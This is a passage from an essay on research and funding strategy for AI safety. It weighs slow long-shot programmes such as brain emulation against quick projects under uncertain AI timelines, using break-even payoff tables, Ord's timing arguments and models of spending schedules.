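|---|---|---|
| The same in all three scenarios | 18% | 21% |
| Neglectedness: three times as large in 2027 as in 2035, and half as large in 2045 | 8% | 10% |
| Logistic curve, with success chances of 70%, 90% and 95% | 10% | 12% |
| Logistic curve, with success chances of 1%, 10% and 20% | 31% | 33% |

The choice of whose values to use makes little difference to the result. The assumptions about risk reduction change it up to fourfold, and can raise or lower it from 22 per cent. An evaluator therefore has no good reason to give long timelines extra weight by default. A pessimist can raise the figure by about half, but someone who expects late AI to go well, or many more people to work on it, should cut it by about half.

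The 2027 scenario adds nothing to the slow programme's value, though it affects the comparison with quicker projects. MacAskill and Taylor both think the future would be much better if AI research were automated in 2035. But if risk reduction is the same in all three scenarios, 60 to 65 per cent of the programme's value still comes from the 2045 scenario, because the programme is far more likely to be ready by then.

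A further difficulty with research on brain-like AGI is that late AI may be more dangerous than is assumed in these figures. MacAskill and Taylor expect progress after automation to be slower on longer timelines, which would give institutions more time to respond. In 2020 Kokotajlo expected it to be faster on longer timelines, because developers would have much more computing power ready for any new algorithm and a new kind of AI would be more likely to have caused the advance. MacAskill and Taylor also accept that current language models may be unusually safe because they learn so much about human values from human writing, and a late successor might lack that advantage.

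Greater danger can raise or lower leverage. If the optimist put the chance of success with AI in 2045 at 80 per cent instead of 95, their figure in the table would rise from 10 to 17 per cent on Taylor's values, because there would be more risk left to reduce. If the pessimist put it at 5 per cent instead of 20, their figure would drop from 31 to 22 per cent, because late AI would then offer little chance of success.

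## Deciding what to start now

Suppose a funder can afford only one of two projects that cost the same, one quick and one slow. The slow project is more likely to arrive too late, so it is worth choosing only if it would do more good than the quick one when both arrive on time. The funder can calculate how many times more good it must do by dividing the quick project's probability of arriving on time by the slow project's.

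### The break-even payoff

In the example with even odds on a fast world (a hazard of 0.30 a year) and a slow world (0.03), a two-year project has a 75 per cent chance of being on time and a twenty-year programme has a 28 per cent chance. To match the project's value, the programme therefore needs 2.7 times the payoff, after adjusting both payoffs for the chance of technical success. That multiple falls to 2.2 if effort does twice as much good in the slow world as in the fast one, and rises to 3.7 if it does half as much.

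The hypothetical long shot would pass this test against the modest project. It has a 5 per cent chance of technical success and would be worth 1,000 units if it succeeded, while the modest project has a 60 per cent chance and would be worth 20. Ignoring lateness, their expected values are 50 and 12 units, a ratio of about 4.2.

Shorter timelines can make the test much harder for a long shot to pass. The last column of the table shows the payoff a long shot needs, before discounting for the chance of technical failure, if it has a 5 per cent chance of success and the quick project has a 60 per cent chance.

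| Timelines | 2-year project on time | 20-year programme on time | Break-even multiple | Multiple for a long shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards of 0.30 and 0.03, even odds | 75% | 28% | 2.7 | 32 |
| Same hazards, 20% chance of the slow world | 63% | 11% | 5.6 | 67 |
| Same hazards, 5% chance of the slow world | 57% | 3% | 19 | 230 |
| Hazards of 0.60 and 0.30, even odds | 43% | 0.1% | 340 | 4,100 |

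The payoff is limited by how much risk there is to remove. If the quick project would remove 1 per cent of the risk from AI, removing all of it would do only 100 times as much good. In the first row, the long shot would have to remove about a third of the risk, and in the second about two-thirds. In the third row, even removing all the risk would not be enough. If the quick project would remove only 0.1 per cent, the limit rises to 1,000 times, which is high enough for the third row but not for the last.

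A short median wait for AI is not enough to rule out a slow programme. With even odds on the slow world, doubling the fast world's hazard to 0.60 cuts the median from six years to under four. But the break-even multiple falls only from 2.7 to 2.3, because the quick project would often be late too. Slow programmes become hopeless only when the slow world is very unlikely, and their value then depends almost entirely on how much unfinished work is worth. In the last row, if the programme keeps 3 per cent of its value when it is late and the quick project keeps nothing, the multiple drops from 340 to 14.

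These figures help test Ord's guess in the Forethought essay that a best option taking 5 to 10 years remains the best about half the time. On Ord's forecast, such an option has to be only 1.2 to 1.7 times as good as a two-year alternative to stay ahead of it. Many best options have a bigger lead than that, so lateness alone would rarely change the choice. Ord is more cautious partly because his guess also accounts for neglectedness, which in some cases matters more than lateness.

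### Reasons to wait and reasons to start early

Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, considered how the value of work depends on when people do it. The main reason to wait is what Ord calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone might spend a decade trying to make self-improving AI safe and then learn that another part of the problem mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done too early had less than a tenth of the value it would have later.

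The risk of starting too early varies a lot between long-shot programmes. Research on brain-like AGI depends on a guess about what kind of AI will come next. Other work can become redundant, which is why ARIA cancelled its £18 million award. A brain map does not depend on the design of future AI, but it may become far cheaper to make, as the falling cost estimates for mapping a mouse brain suggest.

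Ord gave four reasons to do some work early:

- Course setting means finding out which direction to take. A change of direction saves more the earlier it comes.
- Self-improvement means gaining skills or other capacities that last and need little upkeep.
- Growth means using labour now to produce more labour later, for example by recruiting people who then recruit others.
- Serial depth is the number of stages that have to follow one another, as each floor of a skyscraper has to wait for the one below.

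Course setting is a reason to begin a long shot with the work that would show soonest that the approach cannot succeed. Suppose a programme costs £100 million and has a 5 per cent chance of success, and the first £10 million pays for a test that would detect half of the approaches that are going to fail. If the funder stops whenever the test detects a failure, the expected cost falls to £57 million and the chance of success stays the same. In the first row of the table, the break-even multiple would drop from 2.7 to about 1.5, provided the funder has an equally good use for the money saved. For emulation, this favours early experiments on how neurons learn, since a scan is of little use without that knowledge.

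It makes sense to build tools early if they will make later research easier. A faster microscope, for example, makes every later scan cheaper, so most of the scanning can wait until it is built. Learning a skill early is riskier, because AI can make the skill obsolete. Someone who spent years learning to write machine-checked proofs by hand now has less of an advantage than they expected, though they may still be good at judging specifications.

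The case for growth depends on the hazard rate. If a field's workforce grows by a proportion g each year and the deadline has a hazard rate h, the expected labour available before the deadline grows at roughly g − h. In 2014 Ord thought that money in the stock market might earn a few per cent a year and that recruitment could achieve double-digit growth for a while. In the slow world, the market's return would roughly match the 3 per cent hazard and growth from recruitment would far exceed it. In the fast world, a field would have to grow by more than 30 per cent a year to outpace the hazard, which a field as small as brain emulation might manage, but only briefly.

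Ord was least sure about serial depth, because examples from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead. Some long shots clearly need more time, such as a plan that has to wait for children to grow up. For research that people can do on computers, the evidence is mixed. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research effort or the means of dividing it up and combining the results. Teams of AI agents improve those means. The essay suggests that in the past a shortage of effort was usually the main limit, which weakens the case for starting theory early just because it has many steps.

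These factors led Ord to recommend about a decade of mostly course setting, self-improvement and growth, followed by more direct research on specific risks. He made exceptions for early research that might be needed to show that a risk was credible or to attract academics. A commenter went further, arguing that a movement needs real research to build itself around, because people who only talk about doing research attract others who like to talk about it.

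### How the 2014 assumption has aged

The recommendation assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. That assumption came from a survey in which the median expert expected roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median leading researcher expected it by 2050. The 2040 date was about right if Ord's current median for transformative AI, 2038, is correct, but more than a decade too late if the AI Futures Project's forecasts are. Either way, twelve of those years have passed, and the decade of preparation ended in 2024. Anyone following the original schedule should now be putting more effort into direct research.

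The essay's more serious weakness is that it treated a median as a safe interval, although half of the probability lies before it. Waiting made slow programmes less likely to finish in time. A twenty-year programme that began in mid-2014 would finish in 2034, with about a 65 per cent chance of being in time on Ord's current forecast. If it starts now, the chance is 43 per cent, about a third lower. Waiting could still have been worthwhile for research that depended on the form AI would take, since the design behind today's language models dates only from 2017. If early research of this kind was worth less than a tenth as much as later research, waiting gained far more than it lost. The case for waiting was much weaker for theory that would apply to any kind of AI.

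People disagree about whether preparation was good enough. In January 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for many people who work on these risks, revived Ord's essay and asked whether more should have gone into community growth and less into research over the past decade. One respondent thought so, because the community still had less talent and power than big problems demand.

### Doing quick work first

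In a reply to Ord's 2026 essay, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argues that most people should focus on short timelines. He gives about a 25 per cent chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years, and 50 per cent within five. He agrees that timelines are uncertain but argues that quick work is easier to aim well and that the worlds where AI comes soon are more dangerous. He also argues that work focused on short timelines generally remains useful if AI comes late, whereas work aimed at long timelines tends to help less if AI comes soon.

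The asymmetry probably holds better for people than for their results. Someone who has spent three years testing language models has learned how to do research and can move to another problem, but their results may not stay useful. Cook and Corlouer guessed in 2022 that if AGI did not arrive until 2050, only 1 to 30 per cent of research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful.

This affects the break-even payoff, which was calculated on the assumption that a quick project keeps its full value however late AI arrives. If the project keeps only 30 per cent of its value in the slow world, the twenty-year programme needs 1.5 times the payoff instead of 2.7. If it keeps 1 per cent, the two need about the same payoff. Poor transfer from quick work to late AI can therefore help slow programmes more than doubling the slow world's leverage would.

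But a researcher who can switch does not have to choose one kind of work permanently. In the two-world example, finishing a two-year project before starting the twenty-year programme lowers the programme's chance of being on time only from 27.6 to 25.9 per cent, which reduces its expected value by about 6 per cent. If the quick project keeps its full value, starting the programme immediately is better only if the programme's payoff is more than about 45 times the quick project's.

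But the same argument will apply again in two years. After ten postponements, the programme's chance has fallen to 15 per cent, and the researcher may be close to retirement. Each delay seems to do little harm because the researcher assumes that the programme will start straight afterwards. A researcher who plans to switch should therefore set a date, and a funder might prefer that someone else start the slow programme now.

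### Why a community should hold a mix

An individual can usually do only one thing well, but it would be a mistake for everyone to choose the same one, mainly because of diminishing returns. Suppose 100 people can do either quick work or slow work, and quick work is four times as promising when both have the same number of people. In the logarithmic model that Cotton-Barratt used, the value of adding one person is inversely proportional to the number already there, so the best split is 80 people on quick work and 20 on slow. If 95 are doing quick work and 5 are doing slow work, the next person would do nearly five times as much good on slow work.

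Some programmes need a minimum size before this model applies. Five people can make progress on a theory of agents, but mapping a mouse brain takes many more. A community with few people to spare might therefore do better to staff one or two slow programmes properly than to put a few people on every one.

Cotton-Barratt also recommended separate efforts for early and late AI rather than a single strategy for both. If AI arrives early, researchers may have to assume a particular design to have at least some cases solved, while more time would allow a more general approach. A compromise could be too slow for early AI and too narrow for late AI.

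Personal fit is another reason for a mix. A mathematician may be twice as productive in theory as in testing language models, and the reverse may be true of an engineer. If both followed the same advice about timelines, one would be half as productive as they could be. People can also make one another's work more valuable. 80,000 Hours' *Should you play to your comparative advantage when choosing your career?* gives the example of organising events and marketing them, each of which is worth more when the other is done well. In formal guarantees, better specifications and better proof tools likewise make each other more useful.

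In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord argues that when choosing careers, people well placed to achieve something now should carry on, while those with a rare chance to build an institution or rise to influence over a decade should not give it up just because AI might arrive first. He counts alternatives to current alignment methods among the worthwhile slow projects. The community has to make sure somebody is preparing for each plausible date, but individuals need not prepare for all of them.

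When researchers disagree about timelines, the field can end up with a mix of slow and quick work without anyone planning it. Suppose a slow programme would do 10 times as much good as a quick one, after allowing for technical success. Someone who gives the slow world a 50 per cent chance needs the programme to do at least 2.7 times as much good, so they should choose it. Someone who gives the slow world a 5 per cent chance needs 19 times as much, so they should choose quick work. If half of the community held each view and they all adopted the average, 27.5 per cent, each would need 4.3 times as much, and all of them might join the slow programme. A funder who can see the whole field should use the pooled forecast to divide funding between the two kinds of work, but does not need every researcher to share that forecast.

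This natural mix disappears if people copy one another or share a fear of looking foolish. That fear can steer them away from the best decision available at the time, since even the best decision can turn out badly. Ord thinks people now avoid slow projects partly because they imagine how they would feel if AI made years of their work obsolete. In 2015 Cotton-Barratt suspected that the same kind of embarrassment was pushing people the other way, because few would want to spend twenty years preparing for early AI that probably would not come and then see the effort look like a waste.

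### How fast to spend

A funder also has to decide how much money to spend now and how much to save. Cook and Corlouer's 2022 model starts with $4 billion for AI safety, which grows by 20 per cent a year at first, slowing to 8.5 per cent. The model discounts later success by 2 per cent a year, mainly because other catastrophes could make the work useless. Doubling the spending on research in a given year produces only 1.23 times as much new research, and doubling the spending on influence over AI developers adds even less. Influence also loses half its value in under three years. Cook supplied the estimates, some of which took him as little as five minutes.

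The model searches for the spending schedule that gives the best chance of a good outcome. The table shows roughly what share of its money the funder should have spent each year from 2022 to 2030. The three levels of difficulty correspond to 25, 10 and 4 per cent chances of success if AGI had arrived in 2022.

| Difficulty | Median arrival in 2030 | Median arrival in 2040 | Median arrival in 2050 |
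|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

Funders were then spending at most about 3 per cent of their capital a year. At medium difficulty, the best schedule was 39 per cent better than spending a constant 4 per cent a year if the median AGI arrival date was 2030, and 12 per cent better if it was 2050. The median dates were 8 to 28 years away in 2022, so the table would understate the right spending rate for anyone who still expects AGI by 2030.

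The highest spending rates depend on being confident about the inputs. When Cook let nearly all of them vary at random, the best constant rate was only 4 to 6 per cent a year. When the rate could change once, the best schedule was about 8 per cent until 2030 and 6 per cent afterwards. These results came from a small number of simulations, but they suggest that a funder who is unsure about timelines should spend steadily and not bet everything on one date.

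Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, compared two AI timeline forecasts, one with a median of 2027 and the other with a median of 2039. A funder who was almost certain of the wrong forecast could improve the outcome by about 20 to 40 per cent by switching to the right one. A funder who already gave both forecasts similar weight gained very little from shifting that weight by a few percentage points. Small adjustments to a broad forecast are therefore unlikely to be worth much effort.

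Other models give lower spending rates. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* recommends spending 5 per cent a year for the first decade even if AGI is only about a decade away. With a median AGI timeline of 100 years, it recommends spending nothing for the first 50. Its author warns that the model wrongly assumes money can instantly produce more research.

In 2026 MacAskill argued that large donors should invest most of their money and give it away during the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves itself. A draft suggested giving about 5 per cent of a donor's current budget before the end of 2029. Carol N (2026) puts the figure at 30 to 50 per cent in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, partly because total philanthropic funding will probably grow faster than investments in AI. If so, each donor's money will matter less later.

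Saving money is much more useful for work that late spending can speed up, such as by buying computing power for AI researchers, than for slow programmes. A larger budget in 2035 can't make up for nine missed years of observing how brains change or working through a theory step by step. A funder that saves most of its money can still pay for this slow work now, and much of it is cheap. Employing five theorists costs far less than scanning a brain, which may be better left until the instruments improve.
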